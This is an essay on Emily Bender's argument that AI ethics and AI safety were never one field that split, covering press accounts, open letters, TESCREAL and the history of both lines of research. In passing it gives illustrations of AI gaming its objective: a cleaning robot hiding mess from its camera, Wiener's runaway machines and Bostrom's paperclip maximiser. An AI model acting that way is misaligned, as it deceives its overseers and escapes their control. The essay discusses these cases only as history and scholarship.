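# Emily Bender's argument that AI ethics and AI safety were never one field that split

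## How the press described two AI camps, 2022 to mid-2023

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. The author's note to her essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023) lists her specialities as the effects of language technology on society and computational linguistics, the study of language with the methods of computer science. Outside linguistics, many readers know her as a co-author of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper on the costs and harms of ever larger language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In July 2023 she published a short post titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". She argued that research on the harms of computing and AI came before concern about AI as a threat to human existence, so the researchers who study those harms and the people who fear a future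 catastrophe never formed one field that later split.

By the time Bender wrote, journalists and commentators had been sorting AI's critics into camps for about a year. Some described separate groups, while others described a single field at odds with itself, or natural allies who had fallen out. Her objection applies to some of these descriptions much more than to others.

### Two kinds of worry

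AI ethics here means research on the social harms of AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and lack of accountability. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave a typical example in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022): a system trained on biased data denies a woman the credit limit it would give a man with identical qualifications.

AI safety means research on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and in line with human aims. One standard problem is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Much of the interest in such problems comes from worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical machine whose only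 aim is to make paperclips. It grows powerful enough to turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making more.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that encode old inequities and spread them at scale. In the credit limit example, a safety researcher would naturally ask whether the designers gave the system the wrong target, while an ethics researcher would ask whose past treatment the data record, who profits from the software, and where the woman can appeal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, add that the two kinds of research also differ in timing, since ethics research has long dealt with injustice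 and tangible harm, whereas safety research has mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

People on each side dispute the labels. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it misidentifies. They also note that some ethics researchers use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular persons or communities. "Alignment", the effort to make an AI system do what people want of it, also varies in meaning. Piper used it for roughly what this account calls AI safety, but according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some writers treat it as a third camp and others place it within one of the other two. A phrase like "the field of AI ethics" can therefore refer to very different groups of people depending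 on who is writing.

### Camps, factions and schisms

The words "camp," "faction" and "schism" imply different histories. Two camps may have nothing in common except the dispute between them, and may have come to it from different starting points. A faction is usually a party inside a larger body, such as a legislature or a movement, though that body may have had factions from the start. "Schism" implies more. The term comes from church history, where it means the division of one communion into two, as when the Latin and Greek churches separated in the eleventh century. Describing a schism between AI ethics and AI safety therefore implies that they were once a single community that later split.

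If that implication holds, there should have been a period when the same people, meetings or institutions dealt with both sets of problems as one subject, followed by a split. Hostility between the groups in 2023 would not establish that they had once been one field, since groups that were never united can also be hostile to each other.

### From Piper's two factions to the extinction statement

Piper's article appeared in the online magazine Vox on 10 August 2022, more than three months before the release of ChatGPT. She described teams at universities and major laboratories working on AI ethics, and others at universities and fewer laboratories working on alignment. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022) reprinted the passage in which she called them "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other". In the same passage,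 she wrote that the ethics researchers thought the alignment researchers were neglecting problems people already had in favour of problems that might never come. Many in alignment, she wrote, thought much of the "ethics" work at top laboratories was public relations that let companies look concerned without changing course. She also quoted an admission by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that some people working on long-term AI policy tended to ignore or minimise the immediate harms.

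Piper thus portrayed two separate groups, though she thought they were often working on similar problems. She held up climate science as a better model, a field where people who study today's heatwaves and people who model the worst case do not treat each other as time-wasters. She was suggesting how AI research might be organised, not describing its history, and her account does not require the two camps to have begun as one.

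Readers could infer a single field even though her article did not present one. A summary of it on a Royal Australian Air Force website describes "essentially two branches of AI ethical research, bias and alignment". This wording makes two groups that disliked each other parts of one discipline called AI ethics.

The tension was already some years old, as Bristow and colleagues note, but open letters and heavy media attention made it much more visible in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter", did the most to raise its visibility. The institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter's page is dated 22 March, and newspapers took it up about a week later. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at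 least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and the automation of jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Their policy demands, many of which could have come from AI ethics researchers, included independent audits, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media, and liability for harm caused by AI.

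To support its opening claim that AI can pose profound risks, the letter cites twelve works in a footnote, listed alphabetically. Bender's Stochastic Parrots paper comes first, directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Further down, a 2021 survey of the ethical and social risks of language models follows a book by Max Tegmark on the future of intelligent life. The letter doesn't discuss the history of these literatures, but a reader who knew them only from that footnote would take them for one body of research warning of the same danger.

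Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter within days. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* was published on Friday 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already present and follow from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign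 citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The four authors also wrote that a letter of this kind from a "longtermist organization" did not surprise them, but that they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had gone along with it. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future count morally as much as people alive now. The authors' wording suggests that they saw longtermists as a different movement with different commitments, rather than as colleagues who had drifted away. The exchange was a small version of Bender's later dispute. The institute had grouped her work with Bostrom's, and she and her co-authors wanted it kept separate.

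On the day of the reply, the news site Semafor published *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), a guide for readers who had lost track of the debate. It opens by stating that the debate over AI's harms "has divided the tech industry into various factions". Some researchers wanted to race ahead, some to proceed with caution, some to concentrate on social problems, and some to stop progress indefinitely. Across these groups, the guide distinguishes five areas of criticism: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. It describes a division within an industry rather than a field of research, and it does not say that the industry's critics had once agreed.

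The guide's two writers disagreed along familiar lines. One wrote that if self-aware machines are about to take over, every other concern becomes secondary. He saw no specific evidence that this will happen, but he called for large public investment in research on containing AI. His colleague traced the most extreme warnings to effective altruism, a small, well-funded subculture whose adherents try to use evidence to do the most good they can. She argued that wealthy donors had given it outsized influence, while badly paid data labellers and victims of deepfake pornography got relatively little attention. Her account comes close to giving the two camps separate origins, because it explains one camp's prominence by its money and ideas rather than by a split within a shared field.

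Others shared her complaint about who dominated the conversation. On 8 May, sixteen women and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South, published an open letter about the coverage. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) reports that they criticised the media for relying on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the harms of AI, and urged journalists to turn to the communities that suffer those harms most. If they were right, the press's choice of experts helped to decide which camp looked like the main one.

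The account that came closest to a one-field picture appeared two weeks later, written by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who had chaired a study group on technology and ethics at Yale. In *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical A.I. principles*, an essay for Fortune, Wallach (2023) lamented that people "who should be natural allies" were fighting each other. "When the field of A.I. ethics appears divided", he warned, vested interests find it easier to brush ethics aside altogether. He used "AI ethics" in a wide sense, sorting the "ethical concerns" about AI into three groups: social justice, fairness and human rights; threats to human existence; and machines in decision-making roles, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. On that usage, existential risk belongs to AI ethics by definition, and any dispute about its importance is a dispute within the field.

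Wallach's main example is poor evidence of a division within a research field, because it was a row between a politician and some researchers. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut had tweeted about ChatGPT, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." AI researchers and ethicists replied that he misunderstood the technology, indulged in futuristic hype and was drawing attention to the wrong issues. Murphy then accused one of them of trying to keep people like him out of the conversation. Wallach thought that both had a point, and in Fortune he presented the exchange as perhaps the best example of "the tension within the field of A.I. ethics". The version that his own institute published a day later, Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), has only "this tension" at that point, though both versions include the sentence about a field that appears divided.

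Even at its strongest, then, Wallach's claim is about the present. He wrote that the field appeared divided, which leaves open whether it had ever been united. His "natural allies" ought to cooperate because of what they want, whether or not they share a past. A reader could still easily conclude that a united field had split, and Bender's objection comes closer to fitting this piece than any other from that spring.

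A week after Wallach's essay, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 other signatories and introduced the statement as "yet another warning" after the pause letter.

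The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does not describe two camps. It announces a "historic coalition" of AI experts with philosophers, ethicists, lawyers, climate scientists and others, and says it is crucial to address the harms that people already feel. Wallach also used the language of alliance, but the release goes further by leaving out the quarrel. This does not prove that AI ethics had joined the coalition. "Ethicist" is a profession, and the notable signatories in the release are laboratory heads, textbook authors, Turing Award winners and professors of subjects such as pandemics and climate change. Researchers on discrimination or labour do not appear among them as a group.

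Some people tried to speak for both concerns. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a separate statement on AI harms, whose signatories included Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, cited a working group when she shared the statement. The group's members held that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both warrant urgent attention.

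The Fortune journalist David Meyer counted "at least three extremes" rather than two camps in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, published on 7 June 2023. Besides people who warned of doom, he described Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who saw the AI boom as a continuation of Big Tech's assault on privacy and workers' rights, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Whittaker and Andreessen both thought fears of superintelligence lacked evidence but agreed on almost nothing else, which makes Meyer's account hard to fit into any story of a field that split in two.

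Wallach, Meyer and Semafor's writers did not use the word "schism". Roytburg and Miller use it freely in a 2025 paper, but they also give the two communities different "genealogies", with safety descending from philosophical work on superintelligence and ethics from critical theory and the social study of science. They seem to mean little more by "schism" than a wide gap. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a "highly fractured Responsible AI research community in 2023", which implies a single community that had fractured.

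## What Bender argued in July 2023

This account of the post rests on works that cite it and on Bender's other publications. On that evidence, her argument has four steps:

1. A schism divides something that was once whole.
2. Research on the social harms of computing and AI began before concern about existential risk from AI (the priority claim).
3. The researchers who study those harms and the people who fear extinction never formed a single field (the separate-origins claim).
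4. "Schism" is therefore the wrong word for the distance between them.

Bender had personal ties to the older research, which the press's story of two AI camps mostly ignored. She joined the University of Washington's Value Sensitive Design lab in 2018, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. That year she and Batya Friedman published a paper on "data statements", structured descriptions of whose language a dataset contains. Friedman had helped to found value sensitive design, a method of taking human values into account while designing a technology, in the 1990s. Bender's own work on the social effects of language technology goes back only to 2016, by the dates in her lecture slides, so she had joined a line of research that others began.

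### Why separate origins matter more than priority

Even if AI ethics came first, that alone would not show that the two were never one field, because a younger group can break away from an older one, as the Methodists did from the Church of England. If people worried about extinction had started out in AI ethics and then left, AI ethics would be the older field and "schism" would be a fair description. Equal age would not show a common origin either, since two fields can start in the same decade without sharing any members.

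If AI ethics is older than AI safety, it cannot have begun as an offshoot of it. The rest of the argument depends on the claim that the two began separately. They must also have stayed separate until 2023, because two groups with different origins could still have merged and later split. If they never formed one field, "schism" is the wrong word regardless of which came first.

The priority claim also depends on where the counting starts. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal shape of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems into practical use, but finds older roots in technology ethics, the social study of science and technology, and safety engineering. The two fields are about the same age if measured by conferences and job titles, though their intellectual roots go back decades. Sharing some of the same roots doesn't make them one field,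 just as economics and ecology are separate fields that both draw on mathematics.

*Views on AI aren't binary*, the revised version of an essay by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), supports the view that the two fields had separate origins. They trace ethics research to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace safety research to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, though they add that its present members belong largely to a distinct community that formed around existential risk. They write that in many cases the two communities "have not substantively interacted". This fits Bender's argument, but it describes the recent past and does not rule out closer contact earlier.

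A defender of the press could also reject the first step of Bender's argument, because many people, apparently including Roytburg and Miller, use "schism" for any deep rift, without implying that the two sides were once united. Against that usage, Bender's argument only corrects vocabulary. It would matter more if the fields' separate histories explained their quarrel. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension comes less from disagreement about values than from different disciplinary backgrounds, and they leave the question to future anthropological work. If so, people hoping for cooperation would have no earlier unity to restore and would have to start with what each group counts as a problem and as evidence.

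### The charges against people who fear extinction

Bristow and colleagues also cite the post for several sharp claims about the existential-risk community. They quote Bender directly for only one of these, her description of elites as "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first", and paraphrase the rest. On their reading, she held that the community's concerns are all fundamentally rooted in eugenics, contain nothing of value, and are untethered from reality. They also cite two other sources for the last claim.

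"Nothing of value" and "untethered from reality" are paraphrases from a list of complaints that safety researchers make about their critics, given there as examples of "pejoratives rather than fully-fleshed out arguments". Bender's own sentences may have been narrower, so it would be unfair to hold her to an "all" or a "nothing" that other people wrote.

The remark about elites is easier to assess. The harms that AI ethics researchers study fall mostly on people with little power. A wealthy engineer is unlikely to lose welfare payments because of an automated fraud check or spend a night in jail because of a false facial recognition match, so the AI disaster he can most easily imagine affecting him is one that affects everybody. This plausibly explains why some people notice one danger and overlook another, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists. A risk can be real even if the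 people who worry about it are mostly those with little else to fear.

Safety researchers can make the same kind of argument. Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) suggests that scholars who see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a catastrophe that kills everyone alike. Häggström, a mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, labels this part of his essay speculative.

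### TESCREAL and the argument from ancestry

The eugenics charge is developed most fully in the work of Timnit Gebru, Bender's co-author on Stochastic Parrots, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* dates to 2023, for seven movements that they regard as one bundle:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism from the 1990s
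- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform the world
- cosmism, which looks forward to merging with machines and spreading through space
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism

According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the acronym arose while Torres was curating a series for the site on eugenics in the twenty-first century. The journal *First Monday* published the full paper in April 2024, nine months after Bender's post.

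Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They argue that the values behind this goal descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises their evidence as primary texts and overlapping circles of people. In her summary, the ideologies behind AGI rank people by a supposedly inborn intelligence and aim to create either a machine that surpasses the highest-ranked people or "enhanced" people who have merged with machines. Under these ideologies, present suffering counts for almost nothing compared with a future in which vast numbers of simulated people live in data centres across the galaxy. Gebru and Torres add that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They would prefer researchers to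 work on well-defined tasks, for which it is possible to write safety protocols.

So far the argument covers only people who want to build AGI. Häggström found a podcast interview in which Torres extends it to people who want to slow AGI development down. Torres reasons that the people now calling for a slowdown cannot be trusted, because both groups come from the same bundle of ideologies. Once they believe they can control a superintelligent machine, Torres argues, they will join the race to build it.

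Häggström concedes part of this: the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and went on racing, and until about 2022 safety researchers treated talk of slowing AI down as almost taboo. But he rejects the method of spending page after page connecting living people to discredited ideas such as eugenics and racism, and calls it "grievance archaeology." He also accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting short a quotation in which Geoffrey Hinton ranked the threat from superior machines above bias and discrimination. They left out the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention.

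Both sides have a point, because a movement's origins are good evidence on some questions and useless on others. If its members have hoped for superintelligence for twenty years, a regulator has reason to ask what they will do when they think it is safe. But the movement's origins can't show whether a machine more capable than its makers would stay under control. The correlation coefficient works even though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who did much to create modern statistics, were eugenicists.

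Bristow and colleagues reach a similar position using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and the conceptions of it. Nearly everyone shares the concept of justice, but people hold different conceptions of it. They suggest that TESCREAL likewise describes one conception of AI safety, with a particular view of AGI's place in human history and of whether AGI is desirable. A critic can reject that conception and still accept the concept of AI safety. They note that even critics of TESCREAL are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts whether the label is informative. The distinction is a good answer to anyone who thinks the whole subject is tainted, but a weaker one to the complaint that one conception has most of the money and influence, because that complaint is about institutions.

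Bender's historical thesis does not depend on any of these charges. AI ethics and AI safety could have grown up apart even if the eugenics genealogy is entirely wrong, and if it is right, people with an ugly intellectual inheritance could still have shared a field with ethics researchers for a time and then left it. The genealogy supports separate origins only in a limited way. If Gebru and Torres have correctly identified the circles where concern about human extinction from AI began, those circles were not AI ethics. This support comes from the list of movements and people, and would be just as strong if every movement on it had been admirable.

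### The same view in her later work

A month after the post, in August 2023, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, published their essay in Scientific American. The essay is about present harms, and it makes no argument about history and doesn't mention eugenics. They write that the real threat is wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, while corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They say "AI doomers" rely on junk science, such as a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. This is the distraction argument, and the magazine headlined the February 2024 print version "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

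Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) groups the camps differently. Penguin Random House's contents list gives its sixth chapter the subtitle "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense". Boosters are the people who promise that AI will bring abundance. According to netwars' review, also titled *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna treat doomers and boosters as sides of the same coin because both ignore harms that are taking place now, and they accuse doomers of promoting "AI safety" with "fake scenarios". In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they write that people who profess concern for humanity's future ought to be working as hard as possible for decarbonisation, but that there is instead a rush towards ever larger models that use ever more energy.

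This goes further than saying that AI ethics and AI safety were never one field, because it also groups the existential-risk community with the industry's promoters. The grouping has some force as a claim about shared assumptions, since both groups expect enormously powerful machines. It is less convincing about aims, since the promoters want to speed the technology up and many in the existential-risk community want to stop it. The book also places the critics in a long tradition. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from Bender and Hanna's book, begins with the 1956 workshop that launched AI research and soon comes to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and spent the rest of his life as a critic of AI.

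In her 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender again cites Weizenbaum, who warned in 1976 against giving computers tasks that demand wisdom. She also cites a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum on how computing obscures accountability. She adopts the TESCREAL genealogy but does not discuss existential risk. She also argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. This fits a little awkwardly with the priority claim, because if "AI" has no clear boundary, then neither does "AI ethics", and the field's history can easily be extended back to any early critic of computers.

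Bender's own list of talks, *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs*, includes only one lecture from 2026, her Katz lecture at the University of Washington on 10 February. The slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), leave out both existential risk and the supposed schism. They add a definition to the April 2025 version, describing "AI" as a marketing term and as the ideology that automating intelligence is possible and valuable. Both versions include a quotation about "a hierarchy of human value" tied to a particular notion of intelligence. This is close to the eugenics charge, but the target is now AI research and marketing in general.

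She is blunter on the podcast she presents with Hanna. In May 2026 they watched clips of a panel on existential risk convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, whose speakers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher David Krueger. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), Bender says of artificial superintelligence that "it's never gonna happen", and that neither the effective altruists nor their opponents on the tech right represent most people on the planet. When Tegmark says that he has been screaming into the void, she interrupts: "YOU'VE been screaming into the void?" He then dates his warnings to "at least 2014". Her retort, a complaint about who went unheard, is the closest she comes to the priority claim in these later statements.

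Bender's forecast about superintelligence is the part of her position that later events could most easily undermine. In the same episode, Krueger says that leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code, and Hanna dismisses this as "bullshit". By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at those companies. That doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming, but it makes "never" harder to defend. Bender's historical thesis concerns where the two groups came from, so it would hold even if the group she distrusts were right about AI.

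Bender's distraction argument has stayed constant. In May 2026, UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her telling the BBC that companies' alarming statements amount to "look over here" and draw attention away from environmental destruction and labour exploitation. The notes for the 16 November 2026 episode of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* accuse leading Democrats of deepening their ties with the tech industry and "'AI safety' grifters", which again groups safety advocates with the industry.

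## Does the history support her? The record from 1950 to 2020

Bender's priority claim is weaker than her other historical claim, that AI ethics and AI safety never formed one field. Still, the two groups had more contact than the word "never" might suggest.

### Loss of control, from Turing to "Concrete Problems"

In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined thinking machines that would never die and could become smarter by talking to each other. He expected them to take control eventually, and credited the idea to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

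Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked the fear out in more detail. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener worried that if a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they may not know until too late when to turn it off. He also worried about machines given the wrong purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold, and a machine trained on war games with the wrong rules for victory might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. People who use such machines, he wrote, had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Safety researchers still study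 this problem of badly specified objectives.

The statistician I. J. Good is an odder ancestor. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he predicted that machines cleverer than people would design all later machines. He is often remembered as an early prophet of runaway AI, and he added the condition that the first such machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. But he also wanted that machine built soon, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one.

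Organised work came much later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It first aimed to build a smarter-than-human machine and turned to the dangers only afterwards. Bostrom introduced his paperclip machine in a 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which began by distinguishing the ethics of superintelligence from the ethical problems of existing automation and information systems. This is useful evidence for Bender, because it shows a founder of the existential-risk literature treating his subject as a separate one from the outset. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that people might get no second chance to correct a superintelligent machine, so they had to work out how to control it before building it.

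"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) brought these worries into ordinary machine learning through five problems that a researcher could work on without having an opinion about extinction. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* lists them as harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervision that can keep pace with the system, safe exploration, and reliability when conditions differ from those in training.

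### Social harms, from Wiener to the fairness conferences

Wiener belongs in this line too. Bynum writes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener began writing and lecturing on the social and ethical challenges of computing soon after the Second World War. In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener warned that automatic factories could cause unemployment worse than the Depression's.

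By the early 1970s, essays about computers and society were common enough to parody. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) opens with a caricature of one. The caricatured essay praises computers, mentions that data banks threaten privacy and that automation threatens jobs, promises a technical fix for both, and closes by asking for more research money. The parody is decent evidence for the priority claim, since it works only if readers already found those worries familiar.

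Weizenbaum complained that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. He wrote that a simple man might ask whether anyone needs huge data banks, whereas technology leads people to ask "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?" AI ethics researchers make much the same complaint about AI safety today. But Weizenbaum also cites Wiener's 1960 article on machines escaping control, in a passage about Pentagon war games and programs that selected targets in Vietnam.

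Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not make judicial or psychiatric decisions even if they could. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes his reason that a computer might reach "correct" decisions, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Better engineering would not answer that objection. Berry also quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that people have no basis for challenging a machine's output once nobody is responsible for it.

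Weizenbaum was writing about judgment and responsibility more than discrimination. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum offered a theory of discrimination by computer systems in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They argued that bias can come from existing social prejudice, technical constraints, or using a system in a setting its designers did not foresee. Machine learning researchers did not take up the subject in large numbers until the 2010s. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, dates the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning to December 2014.

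In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Two conferences also met for the first time that year, one on AI, ethics and society (AIES) and one on fairness, accountability and transparency (now called FAccT).

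### What counts as first

The answer changes with the thing one dates.

| What one counts | Social harms | Loss of control | Which is earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a leading scientist | Wiener, 1950 | Turing, 1951 | Practically a tie |
| A theory of the central problem | Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996 | Wiener, 1960 | Loss of control |
| An organisation devoted to AI | Algorithmic Justice League, 2016 | Singularity Institute, 2000 | Loss of control |
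| A programme within machine learning | Fairness workshop, 2014 | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Social harms, narrowly |
| A regular conference of its own | AIES and FAccT, 2018 | None by early 2021 | Social harms |

Some of these entries are open to argument. The result in the row for organisations would reverse if it included groups concerned with computers in general, such as Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which dates from the early 1980s. Turing and Wiener also wrote about machines taking control, which is not quite the same as human extinction. If only extinction counts, the second line could start with Bostrom, and the record would clearly support Bender.

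Warnings about loss of control are older than most work on biased systems. This is awkward for the priority claim, which compares research on bias with concern about control. People can raise concerns without a laboratory or data, so concerns usually appear earlier. Bender's case is much better if one compares only organised academic research. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described AI safety as "a nascent research community" without an independent conference, although it had regular workshops at the big AI meetings. A companion account, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), treats extinction as the scenario that sets AI safety apart.

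It is easy to trace an existing field's ideas backwards. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* moves from Wiener's essay to the present culture of AI safety within a paragraph, but the Singularity Institute was founded forty years after that essay. For most of that time, Wiener's worry persisted without a research community working on it.

The technical agendas are a poor guide to when concern about existential risk began, because they contain so little about it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that existential risk was "not a topic explicitly discussed at length in any technical research agenda" they knew. Krueger, who later appeared on Senator Sanders's panel, and Critch both knew the literature well. They list five earlier agendas from 2014 to 2018, including "Concrete Problems" and "Aligning Superintelligence with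 Human Interests".

Critch and Krueger also refer to a large volume of thinking about existential risk, much of it informal or non-technical, so this need not be an admission that the field hardly existed in 2020, though a defender of Bender might read it that way. They suggest that little of this thinking had reached the agendas because science fiction had made the topic embarrassing for some academics, and because research that might help to prevent extinction usually had smaller, more concrete uses that were easier to write about. So some of the researchers who wrote about cleaning robots may well have been thinking about extinction too.

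ARCHES also describes fairness, accountability and transparency as ethical problems that people did not often count as safety problems, because they seldom threaten anyone's body or property directly. Critch and Krueger thought these problems could later become matters of human survival if far more powerful systems were badly governed. They hoped for "fruitful collaborations" between ethics and safety work, which suggests that they saw the two as neighbouring fields.

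### Where the two lines met

Machine ethics, the study of whether and how a machine could make moral decisions, is the best candidate for a common ancestor of AI ethics and AI safety. Asaro (2024), in Public Seminar's *The Rise of AI Ethics*, counts it among the roots of AI ethics and describes the earliest work as abstract philosophy, on questions such as whether a computer could apply utilitarianism or whether a sufficiently complex AI should have rights. Safety researchers also drew on it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts how Roman Yampolskiy proposed "safety engineering" in 2013 to correct what he saw as the mistakes of machine ethics, and it calls AI safety the applied side of "the same research road".

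Wendell Wallach came out of this tradition and co-wrote one of its standard books, *Moral Machines* (2009). In his career, the two camps had been part of one conversation, which may be why his Fortune essay used "AI ethics" for both.

But machine ethics was mostly not about the harms that Bender and her colleagues study. Asaro describes work on discrimination and draconian policies towards the poor as another thread, which emerged in the 2010s from sociological analysis and critiques of technology. So if AI safety broke away from anything, it was machine ethics, a branch of philosophy, and Bender's part of AI ethics had other origins.

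"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014), a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, comes closer to joining the subjects. It opens with a bank whose mortgage algorithm turns down black applicants even though it isn't told their race. The algorithm may be picking up race indirectly, for example from addresses. Two of the people most associated with existential risk were writing about racial bias in lending at about the time of the first fairness workshop. They use the case to argue that people must be able to inspect an algorithm's reasoning, then move on to general AI, the moral status of machines, and superintelligence. They say little about lending discrimination as a social institution. The chapter shows that Bostrom and Yudkowsky took the problem seriously, but they could do that without belonging to a community of fairness researchers.

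Conferences brought more people together. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, held meetings in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The second meeting produced 23 principles, which covered privacy, shared prosperity and explanations for automated judicial decisions as well as catastrophic risk and self-improving AI. Belfield reports that several thousand AI researchers signed them, though signing took little time and did not commit anyone to reading the other signatories' papers.

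Belfield goes further and treats all this as the work of one "AI community". Under the heading of ethics and safety, he lists the fairness workshop, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which studied the social effects of AI. He calls the community an "epistemic community", a term for experts who share beliefs about their subject, standards of evidence and a policy project. But he defines it so widely that it is really a profession with some political causes in common. It includes anyone who would describe themselves as working on or with AI, as well as those who analyse its effects or campaign about them, and his other examples include Google employees who opposed a military contract.

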